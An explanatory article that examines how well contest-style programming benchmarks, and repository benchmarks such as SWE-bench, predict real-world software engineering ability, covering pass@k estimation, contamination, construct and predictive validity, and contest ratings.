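# External validity of contest-style programming benchmarks for real-world software engineering

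## How contest and repository benchmarks work, and what external validity means

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks whose answers are marked automatically. Researchers and companies use them to compare large language models, AI systems that write code from instructions in ordinary language. A contest-style benchmark consists of self-contained algorithmic problems, taken from programming contests or modelled on them, and each solution is scored by running it on hidden tests under time and memory limits. A repository task requires a change to an existing codebase, and the change is usually checked by running that codebase's own tests.

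Professional software engineering includes the kind of work that repository benchmarks test, but also much that neither they nor contest benchmarks cover, such as settling what a customer wants, keeping up with changes to other people's libraries, and working with the same design for years. People nonetheless read contest scores as evidence about programming in general. External validity is the extent to which a result holds for tasks, settings and systems other than those tested. For contest scores, it depends on what a model has to do to earn a point.

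### A contest problem from statement to verdict

In a typical contest, competitors get five to ten problems and about three hours. They send their programs to a server, which runs them on hidden tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) reproduces one complete problem, "Backspace", from the contest site Codeforces, where it has a medium difficulty rating of 1500.

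The problem concerns two strings of lowercase letters, s and t. Someone types s one character at a time but may press Backspace in place of any character. Backspace deletes the last remaining character, or does nothing if none remain. The program must print YES if this can produce t and NO if it cannot. In the statement's four examples, "ababa" can become "ba" and "aababa" can become "ababa", but "ababa" cannot become "bb" and "aaa" cannot become "aaaa".

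The problem also limits each input to 100,000 pairs of strings, with at most 100,000 characters in any one string and 200,000 in all the strings together. The program gets 2 seconds and 256 MB of memory. These limits account for much of the difficulty because they rule out the obvious method, which is to try every choice of keystrokes to replace. A string of n characters allows 2ⁿ choices, so at n = 100,000 no computer would ever finish.

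A fast method compares the two strings from the end. If the last letters match, it removes both. If they differ, it removes the last two letters of s, because pressing Backspace instead of typing the last letter also deletes the one before it. The answer is YES if t runs out and NO if s runs out first. For example, if s is "ababa" and t is "bb", the final "a" does not match "b", so the method removes two letters and leaves "aba". The same step then leaves "a", which is too short to produce "bb", so the answer is NO. The method looks at each letter only once, so it runs well within the time limit even on the largest input.

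The hidden tests for Backspace begin with ten pairs and continue with over a hundred more demanding tests. A program passes only if it gives the right output on every test within the time limit. Nobody reads the code, so its layout, naming and comments don't affect the verdict.

A benchmark copies this arrangement offline, and its results are only as reliable as its tests. Li and colleagues found that in earlier collections of contest problems, 30 to 60% of the programs that passed every test were wrong. They generated additional tests for their own collection, CodeContests, and reduced the figure to 4%. Their judging program could still reject correct solutions, because about a quarter of their validation problems allow several correct outputs and the program accepted only one.

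### A repository task from issue report to test run

A repository holds a project's files and the history of their changes. Users report bugs or request features in tickets called issues. A developer who has a fix submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and may merge into the codebase. The change is written as a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add.

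Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for repository tasks with *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294. Each of these resolved an issue, changed the project's test files, made at least one failing test pass, and was merged by the maintainers. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, and the human fix changes about 33 lines.

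One task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A Sphinx extension was formatting the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain configuration setting was on. The issue describes the fault, quotes the code that the reporter suspects and gives examples that reproduce it. The model receives the issue and the codebase as it stood before the human fix, and must produce a patch. Marking then goes as follows:

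1. The evaluation program restores the old version of the codebase and installs it with the other software it depends on.
2. It adds the tests from the human pull request, which the model has not seen.
3. It applies the model's patch.
4. It runs the tests and checks two lists. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check the reported issue. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed both before and after, so they check that existing behaviour survives.

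The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

On the Sphinx task, SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues trained for this kind of work, edited the right function but wrote the code as though the setting were always on. The human fix checks the setting first, as a neighbouring function in the same file already did. A test that generates documentation with the setting off failed, so the task counted as unresolved. A solution to Backspace could not make this kind of mistake, because the problem has no surrounding code whose conventions it could break.

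In those first experiments, a search program picked out some files and the model wrote its patch in one go. Models now usually work inside a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, runs its code and feeds back the results. The model can search the codebase, run a test, read the error message and try again before it submits its answer. The score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Its success rate ranged from 58.0% to 79.8% across nine scaffolds, a spread they compare to the difference between generations of models.

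### pass@1 and pass@k

Language models produce their output partly by chance, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k attempts, so pass@1 is the share it solves with a single attempt.

Drawing exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy figure. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, popularised a better estimate. For each problem, generate a larger number of attempts n, count the c correct ones, and compute

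$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

then average over all problems. The denominator counts the ways to choose k attempts from the n. The numerator counts the ways to choose k attempts that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random selection of k attempts contains no correct program.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 are correct. Pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts and 21 ways to choose five wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. If the benchmark has one other problem and all 10 attempts at it fail, the averages are 0.15 for pass@1 and 0.46 for pass@5. Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@5 directly from the observed success rate is biased and gives a result that is too low on average. For the first problem, that calculation is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83.

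The choice of k can greatly change the result. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Reaching the higher figure requires a way to identify a correct program among the hundred, and that experiment used the benchmark's own tests. A programmer with a new task has no such tests. Li and colleagues dealt with this by letting their system write any number of programs for a problem but submit only ten to the hidden tests.

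### From HumanEval to repositories

Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python functions for a model to complete from a description, with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which included more than ten repositories of solutions to Codeforces problems. Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, was therefore a concern from the start, since a model may recall a solution that it could not have worked out.

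APPS, from Hendrycks and colleagues in the same year, was much larger, with 5,000 training problems and 5,000 test problems. Most of the test problems called for whole programs that read input and print output, as in a contest. AlphaCode, from Li and colleagues, followed in 2022. It placed on average within the top 54.3% of entrants in ten simulated Codeforces contests, a first for a computer system. Li and colleagues also split their problems by date, so that all training material was older than all test material. To measure the effect of this split, they submitted one known solution from each training problem, unchanged, to the validation problems. These programs solved 4.1% of the validation problems under a random split and none under the split by date.

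*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) contains 511 problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, published between May 2023 and May 2024 and each labelled with its release date. Evaluators can therefore score a model only on problems published after its training data ends. One DeepSeek model scored much lower on LeetCode problems released after August 2023, which suggests that its training data included some of the older ones. Filtering by date protects against exact copies, but a new problem may still closely resemble an old one. The
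 collection also left out the hardest contest problems, which models at the time could rarely solve. A successor, LiveCodeBench Pro, includes them.

SWE-bench appeared in October 2023. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of its tasks. In CACM's *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, Google engineer Satish Chandra recounts how researchers moved from HumanEval's puzzle-like questions to SWE-bench, and how that move encouraged systems that call a model repeatedly with tools. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks screened by professional developers, became the standard version, though it also turned out to have faults. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) added 1,632 tasks in seven programming languages.

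Contest problems have since become less common in the reports that accompany new models. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) lists nine coding benchmarks from the October 2026 reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, none of them contest-style. The technical report on Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, was closer to the older practice. According to JetBrains Research's *The Benchmark Meaning Gap*, it gave results on four coding benchmarks, all of them self-contained.

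### Construct, external and predictive validity

Coding ability is what psychologists call a construct, a property that can't be observed directly, so a test has to measure it through something observable. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability people take it to measure. Two models might both solve Backspace, one by working out the method of reading from the end and the other by repeating a solution from its training data. Both would pass the hidden tests and earn the point, but the point would be a valid measure of skill in devising algorithms only for the first model.

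Benchmark designers often don't state clearly which ability they are testing. Berndt and colleagues examined the eight benchmarks on their list that had enough documentation and found an explicit statement of the ability for only two. They had to infer it from the tasks for the other six. They add that this does not make any of the benchmarks invalid. However, without a clear statement, readers cannot judge whether the tasks cover the ability in question.

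External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the conditions in which it was measured. If a model solves 80 of 100 recent LeetCode problems in Python, it might or might not do as well on AtCoder, in C++, on next year's problems or inside a different scaffold. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a claim that a finding generalises should specify the populations, tasks, settings, time frames and AI implementations it covers. The external validity of a contest score therefore depends on what the score is being generalised to, and it may be high for another contest site but low for a bank's payment system.

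Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a separate outcome that people care about, called the criterion. For example, a company could score six models on contest problems in January, assign them to comparable teams, and in June measure the share of each model's patches that maintainers had merged. The better the January scores forecast the June shares, the higher their predictive validity for that criterion. Time saved would be another criterion. Reiter, in *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?*, contrasts SWE-bench with a study of engineers using an AI assistant on real projects. In January 2025, he knew of no data on whether success on SWE-bench would carry over to the kind of work in that study.

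A score can be high on one kind of validity and low on another. Contest scores could predict merged patches simply because newer and larger models tend to be better at everything, even if solving contest problems had little to do with engineering. The prediction would then fail for a model trained specially for contests.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

The usual reading of a contest score passes through four claims, each broader than the last:

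1. The model solves these problems.
2. The model solves contest problems generally.
3. The model programs well generally.
4. The model does engineering work well.

The claim that a model solves the problems in a benchmark can be checked almost directly, but it still requires tests that catch wrong programs and a record of how many attempts the model had and what scaffold it used. The claim that a model solves contest problems in general requires problems published after the training data ends, from more than one site and level of difficulty.

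Evaluators need other kinds of tasks to show that a model programs well in general, such as repairing a faulty program, predicting a program's output or changing a repository. If models that score well on one kind of task also tend to score well on the others, that is some evidence of general ability. Training experiments can provide more. If the scores reflect a common skill, training on contest problems should also improve performance on the other tasks, an effect called transfer. The claim about engineering work requires measures from outside benchmarks, such as whether maintainers accept the code, how often they later have to undo it, and how much time it saves. Berndt and colleagues point out that writing code that passes its tests does not establish that a system can understand requirements, design an architecture, review code or maintain existing software.

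Adding more contest problems cannot replace these other kinds of evidence. Reynolds (2026) explains why in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, using a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that any set of observations fits many incompatible generalisations. A model's success on 500 contest problems fits the descriptions "can program" and "can devise short algorithms from complete specifications" equally well. Both descriptions lead to the same prediction for every further contest problem, and the predictions differ only for a task such as the Sphinx one.

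Reynolds's main argument is that good evidence for each step does not automatically add up to good evidence for the whole. Suppose one study finds that contest scores track scores on repository tasks, and another finds that high scores on repository tasks go with patches that maintainers merge. If the first study tested bare models with a single prompt, and the second tested models inside scaffolds on a different set of projects, the first study's conclusion is not the premise needed to apply the second. To connect contests to real work, the studies have to match in the system under test, the population of tasks, the conditions, the outcome and the period, or separate evidence has to cover the difference. A company can also avoid the chain by trying a model on a sample of its own work, which would give it direct evidence about engineering in its own setting without using the contest score.

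## How contest problems differ from software engineering tasks

When a company tries a model on its own work, the tasks differ from contest problems in where the requirements come from, how much code already exists, what the new code depends on, who judges it, how long people will use it, and how serious a mistake would be. Repository tasks fall between the two.

| Feature | Contest problem | Repository task | Engineering work |
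|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A complete statement with limits and examples | An issue or written brief, with fixed tests behind it | Requests from customers, colleagues and regulators, often vague or in conflict |
| Existing code | None | One codebase, often with hundreds of thousands of lines | Sometimes many codebases in several languages |
| Dependencies | The language's standard library | Packages at fixed versions | Packages, services and data that other people keep changing |
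| Judge | Hidden tests | The project's tests, sometimes with other criteria | Reviewers, then users |
| Lifetime of the code | Until the verdict | Until the tests have run | Often years |
| Cost of a wrong change | Points or penalty time | A lost point | Anything from a quick repair to an outage or lost data |

A contest problem has a complete statement because its author must mark every competitor's program against the same answers. Requests for real software come from people who want a result and may not have thought about the details. Benchmark designers can reproduce some of this incompleteness. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) requires engineers to write tasks for codebases they know, saying what they want and never how to do it. But the engineers must also supply a working solution and make sure that a machine can grade the result, so someone has settled the main questions before the model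 starts.

One request can also have several completion conditions, some of which depend on others. *Beyond Surface Metrics* (2026) examines this structure in companies' maintenance tasks. Suppose a team is moving customers' addresses to a new database table. It has to copy the old records, switch every program to the new table, and only then delete the old table. Deleting the old table before copying its records would lose data. A contest program has only one condition to meet, printing the right output on every test within the limits.

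The amount of existing code matters because neither the model nor the reviewer can read all of it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes large organisations with many repositories that depend on one another, several languages with separate tools, access boundaries that no single account can cross, and tests too slow or too partial to run in full on every change. In Jarmak's view, the assumption that results from a public benchmark with one repository per task carry over to that scale needs testing. Contest problems are even further from that scale, since everything relevant fits on a page or two.

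The brief for *ExpertCrowd-SWE* authors uses a maintainer's question about a pull request, "would you merge it?" The answer depends on whether the change is correct, avoids breaking anything else, stays within its scope, comes with good tests and will be easy to maintain. Contest tests cover only correctness and speed because nobody will have to extend a contest program later, so a shortcut that makes it unreadable does no harm.

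A competitor who is 70% sure of a program should usually submit it, because a failed submission carries little penalty, whereas an engineer who is equally sure of a change to the way an application charges customers should usually get someone to check it. Contest scoring does not reward a model for that caution.

Repository tasks also differ considerably among themselves. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) compares the code changes in several benchmarks by spread (how widely a change is distributed across files), novelty (how much of it adds rather than deletes code) and centrality (how important the changed code is in the dependency network). Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these properties. SWE-bench and SWE-Gym Lite differed on all three, although both consist mostly of fixing reported issues. A contest solution would be at one end of each scale,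 since it is usually a single file, all of it is new, and no other code depends on it.

### A shortest-path problem and a route planner

A contest problem might describe a city with up to 200,000 junctions and 500,000 one-way roads, each with a travel time between 1 and 1,000,000,000 seconds. The program has two seconds to print the shortest travel time from junction 1 to the last junction, or −1 if no route exists.

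The standard solution is Dijkstra's algorithm, which keeps the best travel time found so far for each junction, starting with 0 for junction 1. It repeatedly takes the unfinished junction with the smallest time, marks that time as final, and checks whether the roads out of it give any other junction a better time. The final time can't be improved, because any other route would have to pass through an unfinished junction that takes at least as long to reach, and no road has a negative travel time.

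In a network of four junctions, the road 1→2 takes 4 seconds, 1→3 takes 1, 3→2 takes 2, 3→4 takes 8 and 2→4 takes 5. Starting from junction 1, the algorithm records 4 seconds for junction 2 and 1 for junction 3. Junction 3 has the smaller time, so its time becomes final. Going through junction 3 reduces the time for junction 2 to 3 seconds and gives junction 4 a time of 9. Junction 2 is next, and its road reduces the time for junction 4 to 8, which is the answer.

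A competitor still has to make real programming decisions. Searching the whole list for the smallest time at every step would take about 40 billion operations on the largest input. A priority queue, a data structure that gives quick access to its smallest item, reduces that to about 12 million. The total travel time can reach about 200 trillion seconds, so the program also needs a number type large enough to store it. The hidden tests can catch a mistake in either decision.

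Now suppose that the operations manager of a delivery company writes to its developers: "Drivers keep zigzagging across town. Can the app plan their routes?" The company has an app for drivers, a website where customers follow their parcels, and a server behind both. Dijkstra's algorithm can supply the travel time between two addresses, but a driver with 12 parcels also needs an order in which to visit them. There are 479,001,600 possible orders. Competitive programmers know a method that builds up the best route for each set of stops and needs only about 590,000 steps, so contest skill is useful here too. But the developers also have to make decisions that the contest problem doesn't contain:

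- **What to minimise.** The fastest route overall may leave a parcel promised for 10 a.m. until last. The manager might care more about late parcels, fuel, or getting drivers home on time.
- **Where travel times come from.** The company could keep its own map or pay a mapping service for each request. Either one may be wrong at rush hour.
- **Whether to write the algorithm at all.** An existing package or the mapping service may already do the job.
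- **What happens when something fails.** The service may not respond, an address may not exist on the map, or a driver may lose signal halfway through a shift.
- **When to change a route.** Customers cancel and roads close, but drivers will find it hard to follow a plan that changes every minute.
- **Who can overrule it.** A driver may know that a certain gate stays locked until noon.
- **Where the code belongs.** The website may already estimate arrival times. If the new planner calculates them separately, customers and drivers could see different times.
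- **How to support old versions.** Some drivers won't have updated the app, and their phones will expect the old list of stops.
- **What to record.** Routes show where employees were all day, so the company has to decide who may see them and when to delete them.
- **How to release it.** The company might begin with one depot, compare the number of late parcels, and keep a way to switch the planner off.

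If this request became a SWE-bench task, the model would not have to make most of these decisions. The task would start from a pull request that the company had merged, and its tests would reflect what the human developers had chosen to minimise and how they had handled failures. The model would still have to find the right place for the code and keep everything else working.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* has used four sources of difficulty that keep more of the original problem: work across several modules, trade-offs in which extra speed sacrifices something the task says must be kept, unwritten conventions that a careful reader could discover, and early decisions that shape later steps. All four occur in the route planner. For example, a developer who decides early to rely on an outside mapping service has to deal later with its price, its failures and its limits on storing data.

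### The case for contests as a measure of core skill

The narrowness of contest problems is also their main advantage, because it helps isolate the skill being measured. A missing file or a misunderstanding about what the manager wanted could explain why a model fails to deliver a good route planner, but not why it fails the shortest-path problem.

Realistic benchmarks often have incomplete problem statements or faulty tests. *BC-Bench* (2026) consists of 101 bug fixes from Microsoft's business software. When its developers examined failures on an earlier version, they found that some problem statements left out necessary information or contained links that couldn't be opened. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) audited EDIT-Bench, which has 108 problems based on developers' real requests to edit code. All 40 models had failed 15 of them, and in 11 of those 15 the fault lay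 with the benchmark rather than the models, such as a test that no program could pass or a requirement that the problem didn't state.

Contests can also supply much stronger tests. The median EDIT-Bench problem has 4 tests. *A-ProS* (2026), a study of automated contest programming, uses 167 problems from the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a competition for university teams, and the archive that hosts them has the complete official test suites. A contest benchmark loses this advantage if it has only partial tests. This happened in the collections before CodeContests, where wrong programs passed at a high rate.

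New contest problems appear constantly, which makes it easier to test models on problems that were not in their training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) used 222 problems of medium difficulty or above from seven months of Codeforces contests. Contests also provide human results for comparison, because many people attempt the same problems under the same conditions. After the 2025 ICPC World Finals, Google DeepMind (2025) could compare Gemini's solving time on each problem with that of the fastest university team, and report that Gemini had solved a problem that no team had. A repository task usually comes with one developer's fix and no record of how many other developers would have failed. Terminal-Bench gives the time an expert would need for each task, but those times are estimates.

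Finally, some engineering does need the skills that contests test. The World Finals problems in *A-ProS* involve network flows, shortest paths, string matching and geometry, all of which are used by people who build databases, compilers, maps or scheduling systems. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur studied how developers use AI to edit code in Copilot Arena, an extension for a popular code editor. Algorithm design and problem solving made up 18% of the activity, behind only backend development (26%) and frontend development (20%), though Copilot Arena's users may not be typical of developers.

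### Necessary skills and sufficient skills

This is a good argument that contests measure something worth measuring. But it shows at most that the skill they measure is necessary for some engineering work. A model with that skill may still be unable to do the work because it lacks another skill the work requires.

Suppose the route planner succeeds only if a model gets five things right: the goal, the algorithm, the place in the codebase, the handling of failures and the release. If the model has an independent 90% chance of getting each right, it will succeed 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and perfect algorithmic skill would raise that only to 66%. If its chance of getting the algorithm right were instead 50%, it would succeed 33% of the time, and raising that chance to 90% would nearly double its success rate. On these assumptions, contest scores are most informative about engineering while models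 are still bad at algorithms, and become less so as models master them. In reality the five skills are probably correlated, but we can't tell how strongly from comparing the tasks.

Whether developers need contest skills at all depends on the job. The delivery company may never need anyone to write Dijkstra's algorithm, because its developers can call a service that already uses something better. They do need to recognise that visiting 12 addresses in the best order is a different problem from finding the quickest road between two of them, and contest practice may help with that. Other work has no obvious connection to contests. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur report that documentation, build configuration, automated testing pipelines and routine upkeep account for 31.4% of pull requests by human developers in a large collection from GitHub. These counts measure frequency and are a poor guide to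 importance, since one badly chosen algorithm can make a service unusable. But they show that a large part of the work makes little use of the skill contests isolate.

The features that make contests easy to score also keep them from testing some engineering skills. OpenAI says in its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model fills in routine gaps in its instructions from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. That ability would be valuable to the delivery company, whose manager hasn't said what the routes should minimise. It would not affect a contest score, because a well-written contest problem leaves nothing to ask. Similarly, *VIBEPASS* (2026) contrasts writing programs from scratch, which most benchmarks emphasise, with real development, where people also have to find faults, write tests that expose them and repair them. Competitors do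 debug, but usually a short program that they or their teammates have just written.

### What engineering benchmarks measure instead

Benchmarks built around engineering tasks are an obvious response to how much contest problems leave out. The nine that Berndt and colleagues took from recent model reports show what these benchmarks measure. The table covers the eight they could analyse fully. The ninth, FrontierSWE, has 34 tasks in areas such as scientific computing and performance optimisation.

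| Benchmark | Tasks | Ability it is meant to measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 newly written tasks in 91 repositories | Software engineering (stated) | Pass rate |
| FrontierCode | 150 tasks by maintainers of 36 repositories | Coding (inferred) | Pass rate, weighted quality score |
| SWE-Atlas | 284 tasks: questions about code, test writing, refactoring | Software engineering (inferred) | Pass rate, quality criteria |
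| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 issues in nine languages | Software engineering (stated) | Pass rate |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 619 tasks with images or video | Bug fixing (inferred) | Pass rate |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 tasks in 41 repositories | Software development (inferred) | Pass rate |
| Terminal-Bench | 66 command-line tasks | Command-line use (inferred) | Pass rate |
| Vibe Code Bench | 100 web applications to build | Web development (inferred) | Share of user workflows that succeed |

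The eight benchmarks have broad labels but use few measures. Seven report the share of tasks passed, and for five of them that is the only metric. FrontierCode's quality score covers the tests a model writes, whether it stays within the scope of the task and whether it follows the codebase's conventions, and a failure on any essential criterion reduces the score to zero. SWE-Atlas has criteria such as how maintainable the code is after refactoring. A language model makes some of the judgements in both benchmarks, and Berndt and colleagues say that researchers still need to check whether those scores reflect quality. How well the scores agree with human maintainers' judgements is a separate question.

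Vibe Code Bench comes closest to testing whether a model can build a product from a request. The model receives a description of a web application, and an automated browser then tries workflows such as signing up or placing an order. There are 964 workflows across all the applications, and each passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. But an AI pipeline generated the descriptions, which went through two rounds of human review and a final audit, so they are more like a specification than the manager's message in the delivery example.

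The nine benchmarks therefore cover much more of the comparison table than contests do, especially existing code and dependencies. They cover much less of the work of settling requirements, and nothing that happens after grading. Berndt and colleagues want future benchmarks to measure how a tool's changes affect a codebase over the long term. Their study is preliminary. One author, with help from a language model, extracted or inferred the abilities from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and the team did not audit any evidence of validity the benchmarks' designers may have. The study shows that a claim about "software engineering capability" needs justification even when the tasks come from real repositories.

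AI laboratories' own reports show a gradual move away from contest scores. OpenAI gives six coding results for GPT-6 Astra, none of them from contest problems. For FrontierCode, the company told the model that "The goal is clean, mergeable code", an instruction that would be pointless in a contest. Google DeepMind's August 2026 report, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, likewise covers production code, long repository tasks, web development and terminal work.

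Google was still publishing contest results earlier in the year. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), from February, lists a rating of 2887 on LiveCodeBench Pro, up from 2439 for the previous model, alongside results on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. The Deep Think evaluation, which included 222 Codeforces problems, dates from the same month. In April, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* reported a LiveCodeBench score of 80.0% for the largest model in a family that people can download and run themselves. Contest scores are therefore missing from the coding results for the newest flagship models, but at Google the change is less than a year old and may not apply to every kind of model. A laboratory can also keep using contest problems in training or internal tests after it stops publishing the scores.

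### What makes benchmark tasks hard

Contest problems and engineering tasks could differ in content and still be hard for the same reasons. If so, a model that copes with harder contest problems would probably cope with harder engineering tasks too. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this. The researchers gave six models one attempt at each of 865 tasks from four benchmarks: HumanEval; MBPP, another set of short Python exercises; 175 LiveCodeBench problems; and BigCodeBench-Hard, whose 148 tasks require functions that use outside software libraries.

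They then measured the complexity of the reference solutions by their length, the number of branches and loops, how deeply these were nested, and several other properties. On LiveCodeBench, models failed more often when the solution was more complex. The strongest single measures explained up to 32% of the variation in failure rates in a linear fit (R² of up to 0.32). On HumanEval and MBPP, the measures explained almost none of the variation. On BigCodeBench-Hard, length and nesting had R² values of 0.14 to 0.15, but these results weren't statistically significant.

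This fits the idea that contest difficulty comes largely from the algorithm, and that harder algorithms often need longer programs with more branches. Even in contests the link is loose, since about two-thirds of the variation remains unexplained. For example, the solution to Backspace is only a few lines long, and the hard part is thinking of reading the strings from the end.

The lack of a clear pattern on the other benchmarks is weaker evidence than it looks, because there is little variation in the results for complexity to explain. All six models solved 113 of the 164 HumanEval tasks and 318 of the 378 MBPP tasks, while each model failed at least 68% of BigCodeBench-Hard. BigCodeBench-Hard also consists of separate functions, so its results can't show what makes repository tasks hard.

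Sharifloo and colleagues inspected the 114 tasks that all six models failed, including 35 from LiveCodeBench and 76 from BigCodeBench-Hard. Flawed or incomplete algorithms were a common source of failure in both groups, with 31 cases in LiveCodeBench and 35 in BigCodeBench-Hard. Models mishandled unusual cases in only one of the LiveCodeBench tasks, but in 27 of the BigCodeBench-Hard tasks. For instance, one task required a program to convert the files in a folder, and every model overlooked the files in its subfolders.

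Many of the BigCodeBench-Hard failures also came from vague instructions combined with strict tests. For example, a model might have to create a spreadsheet file without knowing which column names the tests expected. Writing more complex code does not help, because the model can pass only by guessing those names.

This may have affected the ranking of the models. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on LiveCodeBench, where it solved 121 problems to Llama 3.3 70B's 75. On BigCodeBench-Hard, Llama came first of the six models and solved 47 tasks to Claude's 39. The eight-task gap could be partly luck, since each model had only one attempt at each task, but Sharifloo and colleagues found a plausible reason for it when they read the programs. Llama often followed the instructions literally, while stronger models added sensible assumptions that the tests didn't allow for. One task called for a program to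 go through every address in a network. Claude failed because it skipped two addresses that networks normally reserve for special purposes, as an experienced programmer might. On a real project, a colleague could have told it whether to include them.

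## What results from complete contests show

Sharifloo and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each task, with no time limit and no human opponents. Some of the best-known claims about AI and programming come instead from tests in which a system enters a whole contest.

When a contest starts, only the organisers and their testers have seen the problems, so the solutions can't be in a model's training data. Every entrant has the same number of hours. The rules limit how many programs an entrant may submit, or penalise wrong ones, so a system can't keep guessing. The result is a rank among people who worked on the same problems at the same time.

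The contest's own tests are also hard to rebuild afterwards. For *AetherCode*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected problems from leading contests, along with more than 30,000 correct and incorrect human solutions. Their automatically generated tests rejected 89.9% of the incorrect solutions. To catch the rest, 67 experienced competitors had to write more tests by hand.

AI systems have attempted several major contests with different formats. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the two main student contests. The other two contests in the table are the annual finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* gives part of the rules for these finals.

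| Contest | Entrants | Time | Problems | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) | School students, up to four per country | Two sessions of five hours | Six | Up to 100 points each, with partial credit; at most 50 submissions per problem |
| ICPC World Finals | University teams of three, with one computer per team | Five hours | 12 in 2025 | Solved or unsolved; a 20-minute penalty for each wrong submission before a correct one |
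| AtCoder World Tour Finals, Algorithm | 12 finalists | Seven hours in 2026 | Five in 2026 | Points for each problem |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals, Heuristic | 12 finalists in 2025 | Ten hours in 2025, two days in 2026 | One | Quality of the program's answers on hidden inputs |

### How contest ratings work

Contest sites summarise a competitor's record as a rating. On Codeforces, each problem also receives a difficulty rating after the contest, and a competitor with the same rating as the problem has a 50% chance of solving it. For a competitor rated r and a problem rated d, the formula is

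$$P(\text{solve}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(d-r)/400}}$$

For a system rated 2700 and a problem rated 3000, d − r is 300. Since 10^(300/400) is about 5.62, the system's chance of solving the problem is 1/(1 + 5.62), or about 15%. The same system would solve a problem rated 2000 about 98% of the time.

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, use the formula in reverse. They record which problems a model solved and find the rating that best fits those results. If all the problems had the same difficulty d and the model solved a share p of them, the best fit would be

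$$r = d + 400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Accounting for problem difficulty can reverse the conclusion that a pass rate suggests. OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems that called for the two-pointers technique, but only 37% of those that called for a data structure known as a segment tree. The segment-tree problems were harder, with an average difficulty of 2629 compared with 1777. The simplified formula gives the model a rating of about 1970 for two pointers and about 2540 for segment trees. Zheng and colleagues' full calculation, which uses each problem's own difficulty and an initial assumption about which ratings are likely, gives 1923 and 2495. The model was therefore stronger on segment trees, even though it solved a smaller share of those problems.

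A single rating is most useful when a contestant who is good at one kind of problem tends to be good at the others. Zheng and colleagues found that this was truer of people than of models. The overall rating of o4-mini-high was 2116, but its rating was only about 1500 on interactive problems, where the program exchanges messages with the judge while it runs. The model would have done much worse in a contest with several such problems than its overall rating suggested, so the rating's external validity is limited even within contest programming.

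### LiveCodeBench Pro in June 2025

LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of individual problems that shares several features with a real contest. Its first version had 584 problems from Codeforces and the ICPC and IOI contest series. Zheng and colleagues copied each problem during its contest, before any solutions or discussion appeared online. Former olympiad medallists labelled the problems by topic and studied why programs failed. The models had no deadline and, in the main comparison, had one attempt per problem without tools.

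The benchmark counts problems rated up to 2000 as easy, those above 3000 as hard, and those in between as medium. Of 20 models, o4-mini-high did best, with 83.1% on easy problems and 53.5% on medium ones. Its rating placed it in the top 1.5% of human competitors. All 20 models scored 0% on the hard problems.

The rating formula largely explains that zero. A model rated 2116 has about a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, the boundary between medium and hard, and less for anything harder. The result therefore suggests only that the best model was almost 900 points below the rating at which it would solve half the problems at that boundary, not that there is a special barrier between medium and hard problems.

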